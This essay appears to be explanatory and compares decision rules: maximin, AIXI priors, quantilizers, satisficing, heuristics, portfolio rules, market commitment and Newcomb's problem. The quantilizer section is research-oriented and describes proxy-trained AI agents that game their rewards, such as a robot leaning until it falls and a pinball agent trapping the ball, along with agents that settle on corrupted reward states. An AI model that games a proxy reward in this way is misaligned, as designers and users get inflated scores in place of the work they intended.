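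The equivalence means that any one maximin choice (with randomising allowed) could have come from a reward maximiser with a suitable prior. It doesn't mean that the chooser holds that prior, or that she ought to. If she has good evidence that p is 0.8, choosing B gives her 4 fewer units of expected reward than choosing A. If p is 0.2, B beats A by 4 to 2, but a maximiser who knew this would also have chosen B.

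### Ten thousand random games

Galeazzi and Galeazzi tested these rules on randomly generated symmetric two-player games. Each game had 2 to 15 actions and random whole-number payoffs, either from 0 to 50 or from 0 to 100. For each game, they also drew two, three or seven random probability distributions over the opponent's actions, which served as every player's beliefs. The maximiser averaged the distributions and maximised its expected payoff, while the other rules used the worst case among them.

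A bag of ten marbles shows the difference between two versions of minimax regret. Seven marbles are red, one is blue, and each of the other two could be either colour. A correct bet that a drawn marble is blue pays 3, and a correct bet on red pays 1. *Linear* regret compares each bet with what someone who already knew the colour of the drawn marble would earn. The largest expected regret is 0.9 for red (0.3 × 3, if three marbles are blue) and 0.9 for blue (0.9 × 1, if only one is), so the two bets tie. *Nonlinear* regret compares each bet with the better bet for someone who knew only how many marbles were blue. The largest regret is 0.2 for red and 0.6 for blue, so minimax regret chooses red.

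Galeazzi and Galeazzi did ten runs of 10,000 games for each combination of settings. With five or more actions and at least three distributions, the maximiser had the highest average payoff against every kind of opponent in at least nine of the ten runs. With only two actions, linear regret usually came first, but rarely by a statistically significant margin. Maximin usually came last.

The differences were sometimes small. In one run with three actions, seven distributions and payoffs up to 50, the players faced an opponent who minimised linear regret. The maximiser averaged 32.36 points per game, both versions of minimax regret averaged 32.23, and maximin averaged 31.79.

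In a second set of simulations, each player faced an uncertain state of the world instead of an opponent. Galeazzi and Galeazzi called players' beliefs "good" if their range included the true probabilities and "bad" if it didn't. With good beliefs, the maximiser came first at every setting, except for a tie with nonlinear regret when there were two actions and two distributions. With bad beliefs, the results were much like those for games, including the small advantage for linear regret when there were few actions.

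Part of this follows from the basic result. With two states and two distributions, good beliefs mean that the true probability is equally likely to be anywhere between two known numbers. Their average is then the right probability to use, so no rule with the same information can have a higher expected payoff than the maximiser.

Bad beliefs give the maximiser the wrong probability. Suppose its two estimates of p, the probability of the first state, are 0.6 and 0.9, but the true value could be anywhere outside that range. The maximiser uses 0.75 and chooses A from our three acts. The possible true values of p average about 0.39, which favours C. Galeazzi and Galeazzi point out that someone who knew her beliefs were bad might do better to revise them than to switch to minimax regret.

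The simulations also spread payoffs evenly over a fixed range, so no game had a rare disaster far worse than its other outcomes, and they added up the payoffs from different games. If payoffs multiplied instead, as they might for a family line that has to survive every generation, ten independent rounds of A would leave nothing 89% of the time, while ten rounds of B would always multiply the line by about a million. The simulations are good evidence that maximin does badly on average across unremarkable problems, but little evidence of how it does on the dangerous ones that make people want to use it.

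### Every computable environment

AIXI, Hutter's idealised maximiser, is not limited to a few selected problems, because its *universal prior* gives every computable environment some positive weight. One such prior halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it in a fixed programming language.

No policy can dominate AIXI, since every environment has some weight. Hutter proved this in 2002 and called a policy that no other policy dominates *Pareto optimal*. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal over the computable environments.

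When every computable environment counts, no policy dominates the policy of doing nothing. Any other policy does something at some point, and there is a computable environment that leads to that point and then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that does nothing there and 0 forever to any other agent. The other policy does worse than doing nothing in this environment. The same argument works for any policy. Similarly, nothing would dominate the act that gave 3 in both states if there were a third state in which it gave 3 and the other acts gave 0.

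An average over all environments ranks policies, but the ranking depends on the weights, which depend on the programming language. When the task is only to predict a sequence, the choice of language matters little, because it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. The predictor soon finds out when it is wrong. But an agent that chooses its own actions can hold a false belief forever if the belief stops it from doing anything that would test it.

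Leike and Hutter use this to construct a *dogmatic prior*. Suppose a prior puts 99% of its weight on an environment that behaves normally until the agent acts, then gives reward 0 forever. The other 1% goes to the ordinary mixture of environments. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent expects at most 0.01 from acting, and it does nothing as long as it expects more than that from doing nothing. It never learns otherwise, because both parts of the prior predict the same observations for an agent that does nothing, so the weight stays at 99%.

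This prior is still universal because it gives every computable environment some weight, and it can make AIXI copy any computable policy. If that policy is terrible, AIXI gets close to the lowest possible score on an intelligence measure that uses the ordinary prior. But if the measure uses the dogmatic prior instead, AIXI gets the highest score and the policy it copies scores almost the same, so even a policy of doing nothing can score close to the top.

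Leike and Hutter also give an example about predicting bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. If AIXI has a dogmatic prior for a policy that gets only every third bit right, it averages 1/3, while an agent that guesses at random averages 1/2. The random guesser actually receives more reward, but it doesn't do better on the expected reward that AIXI maximises, because AIXI's prior assigns a high probability to disaster if it guesses.

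A defender of AIXI can object that nobody would choose such a prior, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it without relying on a prior that we already prefer. One proposal is to accept a programming language only if a short program can translate between it and a standard language. In the example with the 1%, the dogmatic language needs at most seven extra bits to run programs written in the ordinary one. Leike and Hutter add that someone must still choose the standard language, and conclude that AIXI's optimality is relative to that choice.

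### Doing well in the end

Another criterion is whether an agent eventually does as well as possible in every environment. At any moment, the agent's expected future reward may fall short of the most that any policy could expect from the same position. *Strong asymptotic optimality* requires this gap to shrink to zero over time, while the weak version requires only the gap's average over time to do so.

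Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no agent achieves strong asymptotic optimality in every computable environment. Orseau had shown in 2010 that AIXI doesn't achieve even weak asymptotic optimality, because it explores only as much as its prior makes worthwhile. It can therefore settle for a mediocre option and never discover a better one.

Some agents that explore more do achieve the weak version, such as BayesExp, which Lattimore designed by adding extra exploration to a Bayesian agent. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves a similar result for *Thompson sampling*, whose expected gap goes to zero. A Thompson sampling agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again.

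BayesExp therefore beats AIXI on this criterion, but the criterion doesn't depend on performance over any finite period. Suppose one agent loses 1 unit of reward at every step for a million steps and nothing after that, while another loses 0.001 at every step forever. Only the first is asymptotically optimal, but the second has the higher total reward until step one billion.

AIXI's own criterion instead emphasises early rewards, because it discounts later ones. If each step counts for 1% less than the one before, all the steps after the first thousand together have 0.004% of the total weight. An agent with that discount could be right to stop exploring early, even if it misses something better.

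Leike and Hutter also point out that an agent can achieve weak asymptotic optimality by walking into a trap. Once every available action leads to a reward of 0 forever, no policy could do better, so the agent's gap from the optimal policy is zero. They add that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that, according to its own beliefs, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

Leike deals with traps by assuming that the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Under this assumption, the total regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than the number of steps, so its average regret per step goes to zero. This regret guarantee rules out the agent that gets stuck, but not the one that wastes its first million steps.

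### Sampling from the top tenth

Worst-case reasoning is more useful when something limits how bad the worst case can be. Jessica Taylor (2016) used this idea in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced her work in *New paper* (2015), which gives the example of a system whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if it causes a crash. The system's proxy reward leaves out something the designers care about, and they don't know which actions would do the hidden harm.

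A *quantilizer* starts from a *base distribution* over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q of the distribution, in proportion to the base probabilities. If q is 0.1, it samples from the top 10%. If q is 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it approaches a maximiser that considers only actions with nonzero base probability.

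Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it, and h(a) its hidden harm, which is never negative. Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If we multiply both sides by h(a) and add up over all actions, we get

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's expected harm. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore causes at most 10 times as much expected harm as the base distribution. The bound holds whichever actions cause the harm, so nobody has to identify them.

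For example, suppose there are 100 actions, equally likely under the base distribution, with proxy rewards of 1, 2, 3, ..., 100. The base level of harm is 1. In the worst case, a single action has a harm of 100 and is among those the agent favours.

| Rule | Average proxy reward | Worst expected harm | Guaranteed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 50.5 | 1 | 49.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 75.5 | 2 | 73.5 |
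| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 95.5 | 10 | 85.5 |
| Proxy maximiser | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If the harmful action is near the bottom of the ranking instead, the maximiser gets 100 and the 0.1-quantilizer averages 95.5. The quantilizer's loss of 4.5 can become much larger if one action is far better than the rest. If the top action had a proxy reward of 1,000, the maximiser would get 1,000, while the quantilizer would average 185.5.

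Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal in a worst-case sense. Among all rules that guarantee at most 1/q times the base level of harm, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy reward. If a rule takes some action with more than 1/q times its base probability, it breaks the guarantee when all the harm comes from that action. Every rule that keeps the guarantee must therefore take each action with at most 1/q times its base probability. The quantilizer gets the most proxy reward within these limits because it gives the action with the highest proxy reward as much probability as its limit allows, then does the same for the next highest, and so on.

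The quantilizer also maximises proxy reward, but with a limit on the probability of each action. A LessWrong discussion, *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, describes quantilizing as maximising a lower bound on expected true utility. It adds that if the proxy's errors get worse quickly enough, it can be better to leave out the highest-scoring actions as well.

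All this assumes that surprises are bad. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that if they can also be good, a different rule has the best guarantee. Suppose an action's true reward can be any amount above its proxy reward, but at most 5 below it. In our example, the maximiser is then guaranteed 95, while the 0.1-quantilizer can average as little as 90.5.

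If hidden gains and losses can be arbitrarily large, only imitation has a guarantee. For example, a hidden loss of a million on the top action and a hidden gain of a million on the bottom one cancel out under the base distribution. But the 0.1-quantilizer never takes the bottom action and takes the top one a tenth of the time, so it loses an expected 100,000.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the base distribution. In one, the designer wanted a one-legged robot to hop forwards, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forwards, and the agent trained on the proxy leaned until it fell over. In another, an agent could get a high score at video pinball by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In the third, a car had to climb a hill to reach a finish line, and the proxy rewarded it for being further to the right.

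Quantilizers earned more true reward than the proxy-trained agent in all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at pinball and at driving the car. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball task. Carey notes that the guarantee is for an ideal quantilizer, whereas these were neural networks trained on a limited number of demonstrations.

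*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies a similar idea to environments in which some states display a false reward. Its agent visits every state, then settles in one picked at random from those whose observed reward meets a threshold. Suppose only one of 100 states is corrupt, and it is among the ten that show a reward of at least 0.9. The agent has a 90% chance of settling in an honest state, so its expected true reward is at least 0.81. A maximiser goes to the state with the highest observed reward. If that is the corrupt state, the maximiser may get a true reward of 0 forever.

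The limit on harm also limits benefit. If the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a cure for a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a 1-in-100,000 chance. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* similarly objects that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the extent that it is more powerful. The objection is right about the trade-off, but in the example with 100 actions, the 0.1-quantilizer still has a much better guarantee than imitation.

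MIRI notes that the method depends heavily on the base distribution and that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes ten trades, choosing each one separately, and the market crashes only if all ten are in the highest-scoring tenth. A trader who followed the base distribution would cause a crash once in 10 billion attempts, while the quantilizer would cause one every time. If the quantilizer ranked whole sequences of ten trades and sampled from the top tenth, the chance of a crash would be at most one in a billion.

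## Whether computing cost is counted

Most of the comparisons so far have ignored the computing time needed to choose a policy. Suppose an exact search takes 30 seconds to find a plan with a reward of 100, while a shortcut takes 1 second to find a plan with a reward of 92. If we subtract c units of reward for each second, exact search scores 100 − 30c and the shortcut scores 92 − c. The shortcut scores higher when 29c > 8, or when c is more than about 0.28.

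| Cost per second | Exact search, net | Shortcut, net |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 97 | 91.9 |
| 8/29 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 91.5 |
| 1 | 70 | 91 |

Sometimes the situation determines how much computing time matters. If nobody needs the plan until tomorrow, the extra seconds don't matter and exact search wins. If someone needs it in 20 seconds, exact search yields nothing, while the shortcut yields 92. If there is always another problem waiting, an hour of exact search solves 120 problems for a total of 12,000, while an hour of shortcuts solves 3,600 for a total of 331,200.

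### Good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon argued that there was no evidence that people in complex situations can do the calculations that maximising requires. He described a simpler procedure, now known as *satisficing*, in which a person sets an *aspiration level* and takes the first option that meets it. The aspiration level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Simon tried a procedure of this kind on two chess positions. Looking ahead eight moves by each player would involve about 10^24 possible lines of play, but he needed to examine fewer than 100.

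Simon's other example is a house seller who must accept or reject each offer before seeing the next. He showed that her best acceptance price on any day is the price she can expect if she keeps the house and sets her later acceptance prices optimally.

Suppose she gets one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and has to take the last one if she gets that far. The last offer averages $15,000, so on the second day she should accept anything above that. Waiting for the second day is therefore worth $16,250, so on the first day she should accept anything above that. Her expected sale price is $16,953.

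A satisficer who accepts anything above $15,000 on the first two days averages $16,875, only $78 less than the first seller. If working out the optimal prices costs more than that in time and trouble, the satisficer does better overall. But the aspiration level has to be sensible. A satisficer who holds out for $18,000 averages $16,440.

The optimal seller also has to know how likely each offer is, and Simon doubted that real sellers do. He accepted that we could call one searcher more rational than another if rewards and search costs were both measurable in money. He added that we usually need a broader criterion to compare two procedures, one that covers both. In this example, that criterion is the sale price minus the cost of deciding.

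### From the best act to the best program

In 1971, I. J. Good described *type II rationality* as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out a difficulty with applying this to one decision at a time. Suppose a chess player has a time limit for each move. A type II rational player carries out whichever sequence of calculations leads to the best move, out of all those she could finish in time. But that will usually be the same move a player with unlimited time would choose. The hard part is now finding the right sequence, and this definition doesn't count the computation needed to find it.

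Russell and Subramanian therefore compare programs instead of acts or deliberations. Let M be a machine, L the set of programs it can run, and V(l, M, E) the expected reward, including the effects of any delay, from running program l on M in a set of environments E. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if its program has the highest V of any program in L.

A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the right move, but it would lose on time. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected score under tournament rules. Optimal play on that computer is therefore well defined, even if nobody knows which program achieves it.

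They also prove which program is best in some simple cases where an agent has several procedures with known running times and expected rewards. If each second reduces the reward by a fixed amount, the best program runs the single procedure with the highest expected reward after that reduction, as in the break-even calculation. If there is a known deadline, it runs the best procedure that can finish in time.

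Running more than one procedure can be worthwhile when the deadline is unpredictable. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next minute, and the agent acts on the best plan it has found by then. Exact search has an even chance of finishing, so it averages 50. The shortcut averages 90.5. A program that runs the shortcut first and then starts the exact search averages 94.3, because it nearly always has a plan worth 92 and sometimes has time to improve it.

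When each second of computing reduces the net reward by 0.5, the shortcut beats exact search, but it doesn't beat a maximiser that chooses between the two programs by net reward, because that maximiser would also run the shortcut. The basic result therefore still holds, but it now applies to programs. It doesn't show how to find the best program.

### Deciding how long to decide

An agent also needs time to work out how long it should think. If each second of thinking lowers the agent's total by 0.2, exact search is worth 94 and the shortcut 91.8. An agent that spends 15 seconds comparing them before choosing exact search ends up with 91, less than if it had run either one immediately. It could first consider whether the comparison was worth making, but that would take time too, and so on without end.

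Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) use this problem in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* to argue against describing limited minds as optimisers under constraints. An agent that stops searching as soon as the costs outweigh the benefits has to estimate both, which can take more knowledge and computation than solving the original problem. Russell and Subramanian agree that deciding how to deliberate is often harder than making the decision.

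One solution is for a designer to choose the program in advance. If each second of computing subtracts 0.5 from the reward, the shortcut earns 6.5 more per decision than exact search. A designer who spends an hour discovering this, at the same rate, uses up 1,800 units of reward and recovers them after 277 decisions. Todd and Gigerenzer describe a similar procedure for classifying heart attack patients, in which a doctor asks at most three yes-or-no questions, about blood pressure, age and an abnormally fast heartbeat. The procedure is quick to use, but they note that decision trees like this one can take a lot of resources to construct. Choosing the program in advance therefore solves the problem for the agent, but the designer can still spend too long looking for the best program.

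Another way to end the regress is to stop at a rule that nobody has optimised. Some chess programs have a fixed limit on how far they look ahead, and Simon's seller can lower her price when offers are poor without calculating anything. Stopping at such a rule doesn't show that it is a good one.

The regress also matters less to someone judging an agent than to the agent itself. Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003), in *Fast, frugal, and rational*, distinguish between calculating what is rational and behaving as if one had. A bird's wing may be close to the best aerodynamic design, although the bird never calculated it. Similarly, an observer can time exact search and the shortcut, subtract a penalty for computing time from each one's reward, and compare the results, even if neither program keeps track of time. Net reward can therefore still serve as a criterion, although the regress is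 a good objection to telling an agent to optimise all its own thinking.

### When free computing doesn't help

A simple rule can also win because it relies less on uncertain estimates. We can often separate this advantage from the saving in computing cost by imagining that computing is free. Exact search would then beat the shortcut by 100 to 92, but free computing would not correct an optimiser's bad estimates.

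In a well-known example from investment, a *mean-variance* optimiser estimates the average return of each asset and how the returns vary together, then chooses the mix with the best balance of return and risk. For 50 assets, it needs 50 averages, 50 variances and 1,225 covariances. The *1/N rule* puts the same amount of money into each asset and needs no estimates.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared this rule with 14 optimising models on seven sets of market data. The models included several designed to reduce the effect of estimation errors. The researchers tested each strategy on returns that it hadn't used for its estimates, and applied three criteria:

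- The *Sharpe ratio* is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns.
- The *certainty-equivalent return* is the guaranteed return that an investor would accept in place of the risky one.
- *Turnover* is the amount of trading that a strategy requires.

None of the 14 models was consistently better than 1/N on any of these criteria. This doesn't mean that 1/N beat them all, because a model could still do better on some of the data. DeMiguel and his co-authors conclude that estimation error outweighed the gain from optimising.

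For example, suppose two funds have independent returns, each averaging 5% a year above the risk-free rate with a standard deviation of 20%. After ten years, the estimate of each average has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, so estimates of 9% and 2% would be unsurprising. An optimiser that treated these estimates as exact would put 82% of the money into the first fund. The resulting portfolio would have a true Sharpe ratio of 0.30, compared with 0.35 for an equal split. As with the optimiser's curse, the optimiser favours the fund that had better luck in the past.

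If the true averages were 9% and 2%, the optimiser would win by 0.46 to 0.39. But it is hard to find out whether they are, because reducing the standard error to one percentage point would take 400 years of data.

In *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, Collins quotes Gerd Gigerenzer's similar claim that an investor with fifty funds would need about five hundred years of data before the mean-variance method did better than 1/N. Collins thinks the research behind the claim is messier than this suggests. The five-hundred-year figure comes from a computer simulation, so it depends on the returns the simulation assumed.

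Later researchers proposed many optimisers that they said did beat 1/N. Li tested 13 of them on many data sets, because results from only a few can be misleading. Suppose 13 rules are tested on three data sets, and each rule has an independent, even chance of beating 1/N on each one. The chance that at least one rule wins on all three is 82%, even though none is really better. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) replicated the original comparison and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*.

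An article in Benefits Canada defends optimisation by arguing that 1/N ignores essential investment knowledge. This is a fair point about investors who know more than they could learn from past returns, but their advantage would come partly from that knowledge. The original comparison is still good evidence against trusting estimates from a short history. It isn't evidence about computing cost, because a computer can find the best mix of 50 assets almost instantly.

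### One good reason

*Take-the-best* is a simple rule that saves effort and can also reduce estimation error. Suppose someone has to guess which of two German cities is larger, using clues such as whether each has a major football team or is a state capital. She checks the clues one at a time, starting with the most reliable, until she finds one on which the cities differ. She then chooses the city that clue favours and ignores the remaining clues.

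Todd and Gigerenzer report how this rule compared with three others on 20 data sets that had an average of 7.7 clues each. *Multiple regression* gives each clue the weight that best fits the training data. *Dawes's rule* counts the clues for and against each option, and *Minimalist* works like take-the-best but checks the clues in random order.

| Rule | Correct on new data | Correct on training data | Clues used |
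|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 71% | 75% | 2.4 |
| Dawes's rule | 69% | 73% | 7.7 |
| Multiple regression | 68% | 77% | 7.7 |
| Minimalist | 65% | 69% | 2.2 |

On the training data, regression was 2 percentage points more accurate than take-the-best but used 5.3 more clues. Take-the-best therefore scores higher there only if each clue used is penalised by more than about 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. On new data, take-the-best was more accurate and used fewer clues, so it scores higher whatever the penalty.

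Regression lost 9 points between the two tests, and take-the-best lost 4. This suggests that regression had fitted its weights to chance patterns in the training data. Minimalist also lost only 4 points, but it was less accurate than regression on both tests, so simplicity alone doesn't ensure accuracy.

Chater and colleagues tested take-the-best on the city problem against stronger competitors, including neural networks, decision trees and models that compare new cases with stored examples. It did well, but not noticeably better than the others. Its win over regression is therefore weak evidence that it would be more accurate than a good statistical method, though it might still need less computation.

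In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) explain the win without appealing to computing cost. They prove that take-the-best and tallying (also called Dawes's rule) are equivalent to Bayesian inference with infinitely strong priors. Ordinary regression is at the opposite extreme, where the data alone determine the weights. Models between the two extremes did better. They argue that if computing is free, it is never best to throw information away. An agent should instead give unreliable information less weight, as the manager did when she discounted her estimates of new suppliers.

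*Robust priors for regularized regression* turns this into a practical method. It first fits a simple rule, either take-the-best or tallying, to the training data. It then fits a regression that uses this rule as its prior, with a penalty for moving away from the rule's weights. With a large enough penalty, the regression agrees completely with the simple rule.

Someone who has to look up every clue by hand might still prefer take-the-best because it saves effort, not because ignoring information makes her guesses more accurate.

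### Putting a price on a correct answer

Some evaluations of AI systems report cost as well as accuracy. ARC Prize runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which test whether a system can solve unfamiliar puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the top entry in its 2025 competition, which set strict computing limits, solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks at a computing cost of $0.20 per task. ARC Prize also tested members of the public, and each task was solved by at least two of them.

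On accuracy alone, a panel of people easily beats the competition entry. But suppose hiring enough people to solve every task and check the answers costs $10 per task. If a correct answer is worth v dollars and a wrong one is harmless, the panel is worth v − 10 dollars per task and the entry 0.24v − 0.20.

| Value of a correct answer | Panel, net per task | Competition entry, net per task |
|---|---|---|
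| $0.50 | −$9.50 | −$0.08 |
| $5 | −$5.00 | $1.00 |
| $12.89 | $2.89 | $2.89 |
| $50 | $40.00 | $11.80 |

If a correct answer is worth less than about $0.83, it is better to use neither the entry nor the panel. The entry is the better choice between about $0.83 and $12.89, and the panel is better above that. The entry cannot necessarily supply any number of answers at $0.83 each, because running it again might not solve the tasks it failed.

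ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task and leaves readers to decide how much a higher score is worth. However, it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. This limit works like a deadline, because a system's cost doesn't lower its score but can exclude it from the leaderboard.

The leaderboard also shows the same model at different reasoning levels, and the gains in score typically shrink as the model spends longer on each task. Suppose a model scores 50% for $3 per task and 53% for $10 at its highest level, while a rival scores 52% for $4. The first model has the higher top score. But if a correct answer is worth $100, the rival nets $48 per task, compared with $47 and $43 for the first model's two settings.

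The reliability of such a comparison depends on where the figures come from. On the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, ARC Prize runs and verifies the results on the semi-private sets of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but developers report the other scores themselves. A price change can also alter the ranking, even if both systems solve the same tasks as before. If the panel's price fell from $10 to $5 per task, the panel would overtake the competition entry once a correct answer was worth $6.32.

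The sellers set the price of running a system, but the value of a correct answer depends on who will use it. A hobbyist who would pay $5 for a solution should choose the competition entry, and a company that would lose $50 without one should hire the panel.

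## What is compared when others respond to the decision rule itself

When a company decides how much to produce, its competitors may adjust their own output to what they expect it to do. If they know how it makes decisions, its decision rule affects its profit through their reaction as well as through the output it chooses. The basic result leaves out this reaction because it assumes that outcomes depend only on acts. When competitors can react to the rule, a maximiser may earn less of its own reward than another rule would have earned in its place.

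### A firm that won't adjust

Suppose two firms sell the same product, have no costs, and each choose how much to produce. The price is 1 − Q, where Q is their total output. A firm whose competitor produces q earns the most by producing (1 − q)/2. If both firms maximise profit and expect each other to do so, each produces 1/3. The price is then 1/3, and each firm earns 1/9.

Now suppose one firm always produces 1/2, and its competitor knows this. The competitor's best reply is 1/4, so the price is 1/4. The committed firm earns 1/8, which is more than it would earn as a profit maximiser.

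| First firm | Second firm | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit | Maximises profit | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Visibly committed to 1/2 | Maximises profit | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Secretly committed to 1/2 | Expects a profit maximiser, so produces 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/18 |
| Visibly committed to 1/2 | Visibly committed to 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The commitment helps only if the competitor sees it and it is binding. Once the competitor has chosen an output of 1/4, the committed firm could raise its profit from 0.125 to 0.141 by cutting its own output to 3/8. But a competitor that expected this cut wouldn't have chosen 1/4.

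Whether a firm "beats" a profit maximiser also depends on whether it has to earn more than its competitor or more than a maximiser would have earned in the same position. A firm visibly committed to producing 0.8 earns 0.08, which is eight times its competitor's 0.01 but less than the 1/9 it would have made by maximising profit.

A defender of the maximiser can answer that "commit to 1/2" should have been on the list of policies, as with the guest who got a bonus for his umbrella habit.

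### Goals that pay by being wrong

A firm can get the same advantage by visibly pursuing a different goal. If it maximises its own profit minus its competitor's, it produces 1/2 regardless of what the competitor does, so it earns the same 1/8.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, compare a player who maximises its true payoff with one who maximises a distorted version of it, such as its payoff plus or minus some multiple of the other player's. They prove that in almost every game of the kind they study, and for almost every type of distortion, some amount of it raises the player's true payoff, provided that the other player can see the distortion.

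Suppose a firm in our market maximises its own profit minus a tenth of its competitor's. It then produces about 0.355 instead of 0.333. If the competitor kept its output at 1/3, this would cost the firm only about 0.0005, because profit hardly changes near its maximum. But the competitor responds by cutting its output to about 0.323, which adds 0.0038 to the firm's profit.

The direction of the distortion matters. A firm that *added* a tenth of its competitor's profit to its own goal would earn about 0.107, less than 1/9. By the theorem, some amount of the distortion helps, but that amount may be negative.

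Heifetz and colleagues use this result against the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman, who argued that competition would drive out firms that failed to maximise profit. The theorem implies that if types with higher true payoffs spread, the population will not converge on pure payoff maximisers.

Maximisers can still survive. Suppose many firms meet in random pairs and recognise each other's type, and each firm either maximises profit or commits to producing 1/2. Committed firms do well while they are rare, but when two of them meet, both earn nothing. The mix is stable when 2 firms in 11 are committed. Both types then earn about 0.102 on average, which is less than they would earn if all the firms maximised profit.

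The theorem covers games with a continuous range of actions and players who see each other's preferences perfectly. When players see those preferences imperfectly, Heifetz and colleagues show only by example that distortions can survive. They also point out that a player can usually gain by hiring a delegate with different preferences. To maximise profit, an owner might therefore hire a manager who dislikes the competitor and so doesn't aim to maximise profit.

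### Newcomb's problem

A competitor can react to a decision rule after seeing it. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, someone reacts instead to a prediction of what the agent will do. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version in which a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

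A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already filled the boxes and left. She put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

| Choice | If the opaque box is full | If it is empty | Average among people who make this choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers end up $979,000 richer on average. But the predictor can no longer change what is in the boxes, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 whether the opaque box is full or empty.

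Both sides accept these figures but disagree about what "expected reward" means. In the basic result, the expected reward of a policy p was E[R given p], and "given" has two possible meanings here.

*Causal* expected reward weights each state by how likely it would be if the agent performed the act. Her choice can't affect the boxes, so the probability x that the opaque box is full is the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000x, and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000x + 1,000. *Evidential* expected reward weights each state by its probability conditional on the act. An agent who learns that she will one-box should be 99% confident that the opaque box is full, and one who learns that she will two-box should be 1% confident, so one-boxing is worth 990,000 and two-boxing is worth 11,000.

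An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) maximises the causal expectation, and one following evidential decision theory (EDT) maximises the evidential expectation. No alternative can beat either theory's choice on that theory's own measure. The two measures didn't conflict for the walker with the umbrella, because her policy neither affected the weather nor gave any evidence about it.

The predictor only has to be slightly better than chance to create the conflict. One-boxing has the higher evidential expectation whenever she is right more than 50.05% of the time. At 51%, it is worth 510,000, compared with 491,000 for two-boxing. In causal terms, two-boxing is always worth 1,000 more, however accurate she is.

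### The smoking lesion

Counting who ends up richer seems to favour EDT, but the same kind of count can lead to strange advice. In another standard example, a lesion makes people want to smoke and also causes cancer in 99% of those who have it. People without the lesion have a 1% risk, and smoking doesn't cause cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000.

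Suppose half of the population has the lesion, and that 90% of those with it smoke, compared with 10% of everyone else. The average smoker gets $109,000 and the average non-smoker $892,000. But if an experimenter decided at random who smoked, the lesion would be equally common in both groups. Smokers would then average $501,000 and non-smokers $500,000.

Standard EDT follows the count of actual smokers and recommends not smoking, although some versions avoid this conclusion. CDT follows the randomised comparison and recommends smoking. If an experimenter randomised the choices in Newcomb's problem after the predictor had left, two-boxers would likewise come out $1,000 ahead.

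### Eight questions about which theory does better

Peter Gerdes, in *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, argues that "theory X is better than theory Y" can stand for many different claims. He lists eight:

1. If a miracle overrode the agent's programming at the moment of choice, following X's advice would lead to a better outcome than following Y's.
2. Actual agents who more often choose what X favours do better than those who more often choose what Y favours.
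3. Actual agents who adopt or apply X do better than those who adopt or apply Y.
4. If a miracle changed how an agent was made, the agent would do better if its choices then fitted X more closely than Y.
5. If a miracle changed how an agent was made, it would do better if it then applied X and not Y.
6. Agents whose programming inclines them to adopt X when they consider it do better than those inclined to adopt Y.
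7. Programmers who make their agents prefer one choice produce more successful agents than those who make them prefer another.
8. Programmers who are themselves inclined to adopt or apply X produce more successful agents than those inclined towards Y.

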